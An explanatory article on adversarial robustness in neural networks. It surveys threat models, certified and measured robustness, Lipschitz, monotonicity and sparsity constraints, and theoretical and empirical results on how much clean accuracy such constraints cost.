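# The accuracy cost of constraining neural networks for robustness, and how to judge whether a small loss is acceptable

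## What does it mean to constrain a network for robustness?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers (such as the pixel values of a photograph, or vectors that represent pieces of text), multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a score for each animal the photograph might show. During training, an algorithm changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on a collection of examples. Ordinary training puts little restriction on the weights as long as the loss goes down. Constraining a network means adding a restriction so that it can compute only functions of a certain kind. One reason to do this is to make the network robust, meaning that it keeps giving good outputs when somebody tampers with its inputs. The restriction often lowers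 the network's performance on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

A very small change to an input can make a neural network mislabel it. In the best-known demonstration, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then changed each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and the network labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence (confidence figures as given in *Adversarial Examples*, 2018). A person cannot tell the two pictures apart. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input that closely resembles a normal one but that an attacker has built to make the model err.

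Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a simple explanation of why such small changes can have a large effect. A unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every input that has a positive weight and lower every input that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the sum the same way. If each of n inputs moves by ε and the weights have average size m, the sum moves by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. With ε = 0.007 and an illustrative m of 0.01, the sum shifts by about 10.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.03, which is why a network can cope well with noise and still fail under attack. In a real network, the attacker uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls as each input value increases.

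Text can be attacked too, although it is discrete, so an attacker must replace characters or words rather than adjust them slightly. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used gradients to choose which character to replace and what to replace it with, and found cases where changing a single character made a text classifier err. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and an attacker can swap those in the same way.

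A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, the stated set of changes an attacker may make to an input. For images, the threat model usually limits the size of the change and specifies how to measure it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) uses the most common setting for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. In this setting, each pixel value may change by at most 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For text, the limit may be a number of replaced tokens. A threat model should also state what the attacker knows. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker has little or no knowledge of it but may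 be able to send queries and read the replies.

### Robustness measured and robustness proved

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. It can be far lower than accuracy on unaltered inputs. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% under attacks of size 8/255.

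Nobody can try every permitted change to an input, so researchers run a set of strong attacks and count the inputs that the network still classifies correctly. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that input, but a failed attack may just have been too weak. Robust accuracy measured this way is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

The alternative is to prove that no change up to the stated size can alter the classification. One can run a solver on a finished network, which takes computing time that grows quickly with the network's size, or build the network so that proofs need little computation, which a Lipschitz bound (defined below) makes possible. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and with such a proof. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because an input may be safe even if nobody can prove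 it. If 60 of 100 test images survive every attack tried and proofs cover 45 of them, the true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, stresses that robustness and provable robustness are separate properties. There may be no way to prove that a model is robust, even if it is hard to deceive. Proofs are easy for a simple linear classifier, but they may cover only changes too small to matter. Such a proof also shows only that a prediction is stable. If the model is wrong about the original picture, the proof guarantees that it stays wrong for every nearby picture, which is why certified robust accuracy counts only correct classifications.

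### Three kinds of constraint

A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the output can change. It is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and y,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L × |x − y|.

The function f(x) = 10x satisfies this with L = 10, and f(x) = 0.5x satisfies it with L = 0.5. An attacker who moves x by 0.1 shifts the first function's output by 1 and the second's by 0.05. The function x² has no Lipschitz bound over the whole number line because its slope grows without limit. For a network with many inputs and outputs, the vertical bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers, but the idea is the same.

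Monotonicity limits the direction of change. A function is monotone if its outputs never fall when any of its inputs rises. For example, 2a + b is monotone, but a − b is not, because raising b lowers the result. An easy way to make a network monotone is to allow no negative weights and to use only activation functions (the simple curves that a network applies between its weighted sums) that never fall. Each layer is then monotone, so the whole network is too. Monotonicity by itself doesn't limit the size of a change. The function 1000x is monotone, yet a small change in x changes the output 1000 times as much.

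Sparsity is the share of a network's weights, or of its active units, that the designer forces to zero. Greater sparsity leaves fewer paths along which a change can travel. For example, a layer with four inputs and four outputs has sixteen weights. If fourteen are set to zero, leaving only y₁ = 0.9x₃ and y₂ = −1.2x₁, the sparsity is 87.5%. An attacker who can alter only x₂ and x₄ cannot change the outputs, but one who can alter x₃ can still change y₁ by 0.9 times as much. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models at OpenAI in which only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They wanted to make the models easier to understand, and found that increasing sparsity while holding the total number of weights fixed made the models less capable.

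A function that returns 5 for every input satisfies all of these constraints. No attacker can change its output, but the function is useless. The constraints are of interest only if a network can satisfy them and still perform its task.

### Built in, penalized, or trained on attacks

Methods for giving a network a property differ in what they guarantee. A hard constraint is built into the architecture or the rule that updates the weights, so the network always has the property. In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) keep weights from going negative by computing each constrained weight W from an unrestricted number V, using the formula W = log(1 + eⱽ). The result is positive for every V, so training can adjust V freely without making W negative. Gao and colleagues constrain the weights directly by setting all but the largest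 in each matrix to zero after each training step.

A penalty is softer than a hard constraint. The designer adds a term to the loss that grows as the network departs from the property, and the training algorithm trades this term off against the errors on the task. For monotonicity, the term might grow wherever the slope is negative. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that such penalties usually apply only at the examples in the dataset. If those examples lie at x = 1, 2 and 3, the function may rise at each of them and still dip at x = 50, and an attacker can try inputs there. Brau and colleagues describe a similar limitation for penalties meant to enforce a Lipschitz bound, which in practice bring the weights close to the permitted set without guaranteeing that they reach it. However, a penalty leaves the network freer to fit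 the data.

Adversarial training leaves the set of possible functions alone and changes the examples. During training, an attack alters the inputs, and the network learns to give the correct answers on the altered versions. In formal terms, the procedure looks for weights that minimize the worst loss an attacker could cause within the threat model:

minimize over the weights: the average, over training examples, of the largest loss that any permitted change can produce.

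The training algorithm can only estimate the largest loss by using an attack, which may miss the worst change, so the finished network has no guarantee of robustness. It can still be much harder to attack. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on attacked inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%, using the same kind of attack for training and testing. The error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84% in one of their comparisons, but according to NIST, adversarial training generally lowers accuracy on clean data.

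One can combine these methods. A hard constraint guarantees only the constrained property. For example, non-negative weights guarantee that a layer is monotone, but it takes a separate proof or experiment to show whether a monotone layer resists attack.

### Where a constraint sits in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts, called sublayers, and a designer can constrain one without the other.

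Attention moves information between tokens. For each position in the text, the model computes how relevant every available position is, turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1, and forms the weighted sum of the vectors those positions supply. The feed-forward sublayer then processes each position on its own, with the same weights everywhere:

FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂.

The feed-forward step multiplies the vector by a matrix of weights W₁, adds constants b₁, replaces negative numbers with zero, then multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second set of constants. In the original transformer, this step widened a vector of 512 numbers to 2,048 and narrowed it back to 512.

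In the sentence "The drug is not safe", the feed-forward sublayer at "safe" has no direct access to the word "not". Attention has to bring that information over before the feed-forward sublayer can work on the combined vector. For this reason, Cooper and colleagues, whose monotone summarization model is the main example below, constrained only the feed-forward sublayers and left attention free to handle negation and contrast, so the model as a whole is not monotone.

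### Counting the cost

Clean performance is how well a model does on ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with. The clean cost of a constraint is the clean performance of an unconstrained baseline model minus that of the constrained model, in points of the chosen score. A matched baseline, which has the same architecture, data and training budget as the constrained model, best isolates the effect of the constraint. For classifiers, the score is normally accuracy. For summarization, which has no single right answer, researchers often use ROUGE, a family of scores that rate a summary by the words and word sequences it shares with a reference summary written by a person.

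*ROUGE* (Lin, 2004) illustrates the scores with the reference "police killed the gunman". Suppose a model produces "police kill the gunman". ROUGE-1 counts single words. Three of the four reference words appear, so the score is 0.75. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. Only "the gunman" recurs among the reference's three pairs, so the score is 1/3. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that is "police … the gunman", which has three words. Recall R is this length divided by the length of the reference, and precision P is the same length divided by the length of the candidate. The evenly weighted form of the score is 2RP/(R + P). Both R and P are 3/4, so ROUGE-L is 0.75. The candidate "the gunman kill police" has the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but its longest shared sequence has only two words, so its ROUGE-L is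 0.5. Precision matters when the candidate and reference differ in length. For example, "police killed the gunman on Tuesday" has perfect recall but a precision of 4/6, so its ROUGE-L is 0.8.

Papers usually multiply these scores by 100 and average them over many documents. On one set of news articles, Cooper and colleagues report an average ROUGE-L of 25.0 for their baseline and 24.2 for the monotone model. The monotone model therefore loses 0.8 points on clean inputs, or 3.2% of the baseline's score. A reader who mistakes 3.2% for 3.2 points will think the loss is four times as large as it is. The 0.8-point loss also doesn't mean that 8 summaries in 1,000 went wrong, because ROUGE measures overlap and doesn't classify summaries as right or wrong.

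Relative figures also depend heavily on the starting point. If a classifier's accuracy drops from 95% to 94%, it loses 1 percentage point, or about 1.1% of its accuracy, but its errors rise by 20%, from 5 to 6 in every 100 inputs. An advocate and a critic of the constraint could each truthfully cite a different one of these figures. The same applies to gains. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack does damage beyond a set threshold. In the summarization experiment, it fell from 63% to 19% when the attacker could replace up to five tokens, a drop of 44 points, or 69.8% in relative terms.

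The monotone model lost 0.8 points on one scale and gained 44 on another. Because the scales measure different things, we can't decide whether to use the model by subtracting one number from the other. The decision depends on how large the loss from a constraint really is and whether the added robustness justifies the loss.

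## Must robustness cost accuracy?

A constrained model may be less accurate than its baseline because the constraint was poorly chosen or training stopped too early, in which case a better method could recover the loss. But if no classifier can be both accurate and robust on a task, some loss is unavoidable, and the only decision is how much to accept. Researchers have proved results that seem to support each view, but these results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data.

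### A task where the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task with one reliable feature and many weak ones. Each example has a label, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The reliable feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and the opposite label otherwise. Each weak feature is drawn at random from a bell curve with variance 1 and mean η times the label, where η is small.

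With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of any one feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cancels most of the noise. The average has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right about 99.87% of the time. A classifier trained only for accuracy will rely on this average, because the reliable feature alone is right only 95% of the time.

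Suppose an attacker may change every feature by up to 0.06, which is twice η. The attacker can push each weak feature against the label, which moves the mean of their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The classifier that relies on this average is then right only 0.13% of the time. The reliable feature would have to move by more than 1 to change sign, so a classifier that reads only this feature keeps its 95% accuracy under attack.

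It would be natural to look for a classifier that combines the two and gets the best of both. Tsipras and colleagues proved that there is none. Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ × p/(1 − p).

When p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

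The proof depends on what the classifier does when the reliable feature points to one label and the weak features point to the other. This conflict occurs in 5% of ordinary inputs, where the weak features are right, and in 95% of attacked inputs, where the reliable feature is right. If the classifier follows the reliable feature in a share q of conflicts, it errs on at least 0.05q of ordinary inputs, so 99% clean accuracy requires q to be at most 0.2. Under attack, it then gets at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of inputs right by following the reliable feature. In the other 5% of attacked inputs, both kinds of feature point to the wrong label. A classifier could get those right only by predicting the opposite of what both indicate, and that rule would fail on most ordinary inputs.

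The bound holds for every classifier, even one designed with exact knowledge of the data distribution, so collecting more data doesn't help. But it assumes an attacker who can move each feature by at least 2η. An attacker limited to changes of 0.01 can only lower the mean of the average to 0.02, and the average still gives the right label 97.7% of the time. The loss also depends on how accurate the reliable feature is. Giving up the weak features lowers accuracy by about 4.9 points when p is 0.95, but by less than half a point when p is 0.995.

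### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong under attack into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

Natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across its decision boundary, which changes the predicted label. In the task above, the classifier that uses the weak features has a natural error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.74%. The classifier that uses the reliable feature has a natural error of 5% and no boundary error.

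This equation holds for every classifier, so it can't by itself show that reducing one kind of error increases the other. Zhang and colleagues gave a small example in which it does. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, the correct label alternates between stripes of width ε, and the attacker may move a point by ε. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but the attacker can change its answer at every point, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%. The equation also led to TRADES, a widely used training method. Its loss has one term for errors on clean inputs and another for the difference between the outputs on an input and on its attacked version, and the designer chooses their relative weight.

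In the striped example, the attacker moves a point to a place where the other label is correct. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls such changes "relevant" because they alter the true class, and calls the rest "irrelevant". The task with weak features is similar. Its attacked inputs look just like ordinary inputs of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong, so an accurate classifier should assign them to that class. The altered panda photograph is different because anyone would still call it a panda.

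Where classes do overlap, the same input can come with different labels, so no classifier can reach zero error. The lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is called the Bayes error. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) uses this overlap to derive an upper bound on the certified robust accuracy of every classifier. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the classes overlap in real data.

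### Are real images far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distance between differently labelled pictures in four standard datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They defined this distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε cannot turn two pictures into the same picture if they are more than 2ε apart.

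| Dataset | Smallest distance between training pictures with different labels | Smallest distance from a test picture to a training picture with a different label | Attack size ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet (animal photographs) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |

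In the training sets, the smallest distance between images of different classes is 3 to 36 times the attack size, depending on the dataset. Anything above twice the attack size is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust on those images. Yang and colleagues had to exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images, such as three of the 73,257 in SVHN.

They then proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are separated in this way. The classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest possible picture of each class and picks the closest class. Suppose classes are at least 2r apart and the input is a picture of a cat. Its distance to the cats is 0, and its distance to any other class is at least 2r. A change smaller than r leaves the distance to the cats below r and every other distance above r, so the answer is still "cat". If the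 distances in CIFAR-10's training set hold for all such pictures, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack size. These distances never change by more than the input does, so they have a Lipschitz bound of 1, and such a bound need not rule out accuracy.

This is a good reply to the claim that a trade-off is inevitable for standard image benchmarks, but it doesn't cover every image task. A larger collection would contain closer pairs, and some real pictures are ambiguous. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution, and that benchmark pictures are cleaner than those in many applications.

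Later theory allows some overlap between the classes. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the decision boundaries of the most accurate classifier and the classifier with the lowest robust error, allowing both boundaries to take any shape. If the data have continuous densities and meet some regularity conditions, the gap between the boundaries is at most a constant times √ε, where ε is the attack size, or a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth. Reducing ε to a quarter therefore halves the first bound and quarters the second. Both labels are almost equally likely near the boundary, so a small shift lowers accuracy only slightly. The task of Tsipras and colleagues falls outside this theorem because its reliable feature takes only two values.

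Some accuracy loss can still remain when the attack size is fixed. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify points from bell-shaped clusters. Adversarial training lowers their clean accuracy by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data, except in a special case. This fits the result of Morris and colleagues, in which the shift disappears only as the attack size goes to zero.

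### A classifier can exist and be out of reach

Yang and colleagues' classifier needs an image's distance to every possible picture of a cat, but no complete list of such pictures exists. A network would have to represent the classes in some compact form, and separation alone does not ensure that such a form exists. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that, in the worst case, a network must be exponentially large to classify separated data correctly, even with no attacker. Ordinary networks classify real images well, so real images must have more structure than separation alone, but it is unclear whether that structure also makes them easy to classify robustly.

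*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a robust classifier may not be learnable even if one exists and an accurate one is learnable. Suppose, for example, that the sign of one input value gives the label, but the value is so small that an attacker can flip its sign. Thirty yes-or-no features that the attacker can't change also determine the label, but through an arbitrary table with 2³⁰ entries, about a billion. A handful of examples is enough to learn the sign rule, which is accurate on unattacked inputs. A robust classifier has to learn the table, and 50,000 examples would fill in fewer than one entry in 20,000.

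With finite data, the guarantees of Morris and colleagues also require a number of examples that grows like (1/ε)^(Cd), where d is the number of input values and C lies between 1.5 and 3. With ε = 0.1, only ten input values and C = 2, this gives 10²⁰ examples. That many examples is sufficient, but a given task may need far fewer. Even so, the result doesn't provide a practical way to find a good robust classifier from data, even when one exists.

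### How correct extra data can do harm

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found that robust training can lower accuracy even when the model can represent the right function, that function is itself robust, and the labels contain no errors. Their argument uses a linear model with three inputs and is easy to illustrate with numbers.

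Let the correct rule be y = a + c, so that the input b is irrelevant. The training set has a single example, (a, b, c) = (0, 0, 1), with y = 1. Many rules fit this example. Suppose training produces the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is y = c. This rule's error on a new input is a.

Suppose we now add (1, 1, 0), an altered version of the example that also has y = 1 under the correct rule. The smallest weights that fit both examples give y = 0.5a + 0.5b + c, so the error on a new input is 0.5a − 0.5b. The weight on a is closer to its correct value, but b now has a weight of 0.5 when it should have none. If a and b vary independently around zero with average squares of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 2.75. If both average squares were 1, the error would fall to 0.5. Adding one more example, (1, 0, 0) with y = 1, would determine all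 three weights and remove the error.

The loss of accuracy comes from having too few examples together with a preference for small weights that doesn't suit the data. Robust training adds a requirement, and the simplest function that satisfies it can be less accurate on other inputs. On this account, the loss should shrink with more training data. Raghunathan and colleagues observed this on CIFAR-10: the gap in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as they enlarged the labelled training set.

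Tsipras and colleagues had seemed to find the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, most clearly on MNIST, but began to reduce it as they added data. Both findings can be right, because the gap can first widen and then narrow as the dataset grows, according to a proof for weak attackers by Min and colleagues (2020), which Raghunathan and colleagues cite.

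If a lack of data causes the loss of accuracy, unlabelled pictures could help, because an accurate standard model can label them. In robust self-training, one trains a standard model, uses it to label new pictures, and then trains a robust model on both the old and the new ones. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) reports that this removes most of the loss in a simple curve-fitting task, and Raghunathan and colleagues proved that it removes all of it in linear regression without noise.

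On CIFAR-10, extra unlabelled data removed only part of the accuracy loss. Without extra images, ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy and adversarial training reached 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 points. With 500,000 unlabelled images, robust self-training raised the robust model's clean accuracy to 91.8% and its robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary model that also used the extra images reached 96.4%, so on a fair comparison the loss was 4.6 points, a little over half of what it had been. More data might close the rest of the gap, or some of it might have another cause.

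### The law of robustness

A network's size can also limit how smooth it is. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input values each and a model with p adjustable parameters. The labels contain some noise, meaning a random part that nobody can predict from the input. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise level, so that it has memorized some of the noise, its Lipschitz constant (the smallest L that satisfies the Lipschitz bound) must be at least of order

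√(nd/p),

leaving aside logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise and on how far below the noise level the model fits.

With 10,000 examples of 100 input values each, about 10,000 parameters are enough to fit the labels, as with n equations in n unknowns. But the formula then gives a Lipschitz constant of about 10. The constant falls to 2 with 250,000 parameters and to 1 with a million. Fitting the labels smoothly therefore takes about d times as many parameters (here, 100 times) as just fitting them.

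The proof relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on most inputs. The probability that a particular function with Lipschitz constant L matches n random labels is therefore only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels. Rearranging this gives the law.

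The result depends on three assumptions. First, the labels must contain noise, because otherwise a small, smooth model might fit them perfectly. Second, the parameters must not be extremely large, and small changes in them must have limited effects on the output. Third, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, the property that smooth functions stay close to their average, which holds for high-dimensional bell curves and for points spread evenly over a sphere.

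Bubeck and Sellke also compare their result with experiments, though they call the comparison "highly speculative". For MNIST, they take 60,000 pictures and guess that the data really vary in 15 to 150 directions, which gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters for a robust network. In earlier experiments, networks trained to be robust began to do well on MNIST with between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters, well above the 100 million to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time.

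The law concerns how closely a model fits its training labels, including the noise. A model doesn't need to memorize noise to predict well on new inputs, so the law doesn't prove that robustness reduces accuracy. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law's conclusion. A small network with a tight Lipschitz bound may therefore have a higher training error than its baseline without losing accuracy on test inputs.

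Recent work has relaxed several of the assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that the law can fail for three-layer networks if their weights are unlimited. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves that it holds for two-layer networks even with unlimited weights, up to a logarithmic factor, if their activation functions consist of straight pieces. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to other input distributions. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) shows that the original formula still holds for data with more extreme values than isoperimetry allows, as long as the number of parameters isn't much larger than the number of examples. Beyond that point, the guarantee weakens to about n√d/p. In the example with 100 input values, this weaker guarantee implies that a smooth fit needs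 at least about 10 times as many parameters as examples, instead of 100.

The original law also suits classifiers poorly, because dividing all of a classifier's scores by 100 makes its Lipschitz constant 100 times smaller without changing any label. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. Under similar assumptions, it finds that a classifier with about n parameters that fits noisy data must have a boundary close to its inputs on average, and that keeping the boundary far away takes about nd parameters. This is a weaker notion of robustness than a worst-case bound, because the average distance can be large even when some inputs are easy to attack.

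A network can also have as many parameters as the law requires and still be easy to attack. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which a simple kind of network, whose first layer keeps its random initial weights, stays fragile at every size.

### Three sources of loss

These arguments describe different ways a constrained model can fall short, and Liu gives the standard way to separate two of them. A trained model's error beyond the unavoidable Bayes error is the sum of an approximation error (how far the best function in the chosen family is from the best function of all) and a generalization error (the extra error from choosing a function from limited data). This assumes that training finds the function that best fits the data. In practice it may not, which adds an optimization error.

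The baseline has all three errors too, so the clean cost is the sum of three differences:

clean cost = change in approximation error + change in optimization error + change in generalization error.

A constraint removes functions from the family, so it cannot reduce the approximation error. It can reduce either of the other two errors, and clean accuracy may then stay the same or rise. In an example from Raghunathan and colleagues, ordinary training on CIFAR-10 reached 94.6% clean accuracy, while training on the most damaging of ten random rotations and shifts reached 95.0%.

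**The family lacks the right function.** The constraint may forbid something the task needs, as when a monotone model has to learn that a higher input should lower the output, or the network may be too small for a smooth fit. More data and longer training don't remove this kind of loss, but a larger network or a looser constraint may. If the task itself rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust, as in the example with one reliable feature, no choice of architecture will help.

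Training can fail to find a good function even when the constrained family contains one. The usual sign is a poor score on the training examples, but this also happens when the family contains no good function. Distinguishing the two cases requires further evidence, such as a proof that a good function exists or a longer training run that finds one.

**The training data are too limited to determine an accurate, robust function.** In this case, the model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones, and the accuracy loss shrinks as data are added. Yang and colleagues found such a gap in an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which classified 99.84% of the training pictures correctly but only 83.51% of the test pictures. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training pictures and 43.51% on test pictures. The network could represent a function that was accurate and robust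 on the training pictures, and training found one, but that function did not generalize to new pictures.

Yang and colleagues tried to narrow this gap with dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of a network trained with TRADES from 91.85% to 94.10% and its robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. An ordinary network with dropout reached a clean accuracy of 96.66%, still about 2.6 points higher. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (October 2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle in adversarial training.

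A single test score is not enough to determine why a constrained model performs worse. The monotone summarization model may have lost 0.8 points in ROUGE-L because its monotone feed-forward sublayers prevent it from producing some good summaries, because training ended too soon, or because there were too few articles. Training scores for the monotone and unconstrained models, along with results at several network and dataset sizes, would help distinguish these causes.

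## How much accuracy do Lipschitz bounds cost in image classifiers?

Lipschitz-bounded image classifiers help to separate the possible causes of an accuracy loss, because researchers have trained them with many layer types, loss functions, network sizes and amounts of data. In 2021, one classified 74.6% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. By 2026 the figure had reached 85.0%, and a larger model that also trained on computer-generated images reached 92.7%. All three models had the same bound, L = 1, so much of the early loss must have come from how people built and trained the networks.

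### From a score gap to a safe radius

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. The margin is the top score minus the runner-up's. Suppose the scores obey a Lipschitz bound L, with distance measured as the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If an attacker changes the picture by a distance r, the list of scores moves by at most L × r.

To change the prediction, the attacker has to close the margin. The most efficient way is to lower the top score and raise the runner-up by the same amount. With a margin of 0.2, each score must move by 0.1, which moves the list of scores by √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.141. In general, closing a margin takes a movement of at least the margin divided by √2. A change to the picture therefore can't alter the prediction if it is smaller than

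safe radius = (top score − runner-up) / (L × √2).

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to certify predictions, as does most work on such networks. The usual radius for CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or about 0.141. A prediction is safe at this radius if its margin is at least 0.141 × 1.414 ≈ 0.2 when L = 1, or 2 when L = 10. Measuring certified robust accuracy therefore takes only one run of the network per picture, to check whether the correct class leads by at least the required margin. The guarantee depends on the software computing L correctly, which some certifiers have failed to do.

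A large margin is weak evidence of robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on the same CIFAR-10 picture. A standard network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the picture by only about 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. A 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, which gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

The radius of 36/255 is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, and within this radius an attacker could change one of them by 36 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or all of them by about two-thirds of a step. Under the threat model with a limit of 8/255 per value, an attacker could change every value by 8 steps, which moves the image about 443/255, some twelve times as far. Certified accuracies at 36/255 are therefore not comparable with robust accuracies under that threat model.

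### Keeping every layer at 1

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of an ordinary network is intractable, but multiplying the constants of its layers gives an upper bound. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. If each of twenty layers has a constant of 1.5, the bound is about 3,300, and even a margin of 10 guarantees a radius of only 0.002. Designers therefore usually keep every layer's constant at 1 or below.

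Layers that shrink their inputs cause the opposite problem. If twenty layers each shrink every vector to 0.9 of its length, the differences between pictures shrink to about 12% of their original size, which keeps the margin small. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

One way to get close to an orthogonal weight matrix W is to add a penalty to the loss:

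(β/2) × ‖WᵀW − I‖².

Here I is the identity matrix, β sets the strength of the penalty, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal, but training may not reach zero. If each of twenty layers ends up with a Lipschitz constant of 1.01, the bound for the whole network is 1.22, and every safe radius shrinks by 18%.

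Parameterization avoids this problem by computing W from an unrestricted matrix V, much as Cooper and colleagues compute their positive weights. For BRONet, their image classifier, Lai and colleagues use

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

If V is the single column (1, 1), this formula turns the vector (a, b) into (−b, −a), which reflects it without changing its length. One such layer can't produce every orthogonal matrix, but two reflections make a rotation. Lai and colleagues found that deep stacks of these layers were competitive with more general ones. The Cayley transform is an older formula for producing orthogonal matrices. AOL ("almost orthogonal layer") instead divides each column of the weight matrix by a number large enough to keep the layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1.

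The third approach trains the orthogonal matrix itself. An ordinary training step would leave the matrix no longer orthogonal, much as a straight step from a point on a circle leaves the circle. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead multiplies the matrix by a small rotation at each update. The algorithm approximates this rotation to save time and corrects the accumulated error after each pass through the training data. This is fast enough for very large networks. On ImageNet, a pass through the data took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt model with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

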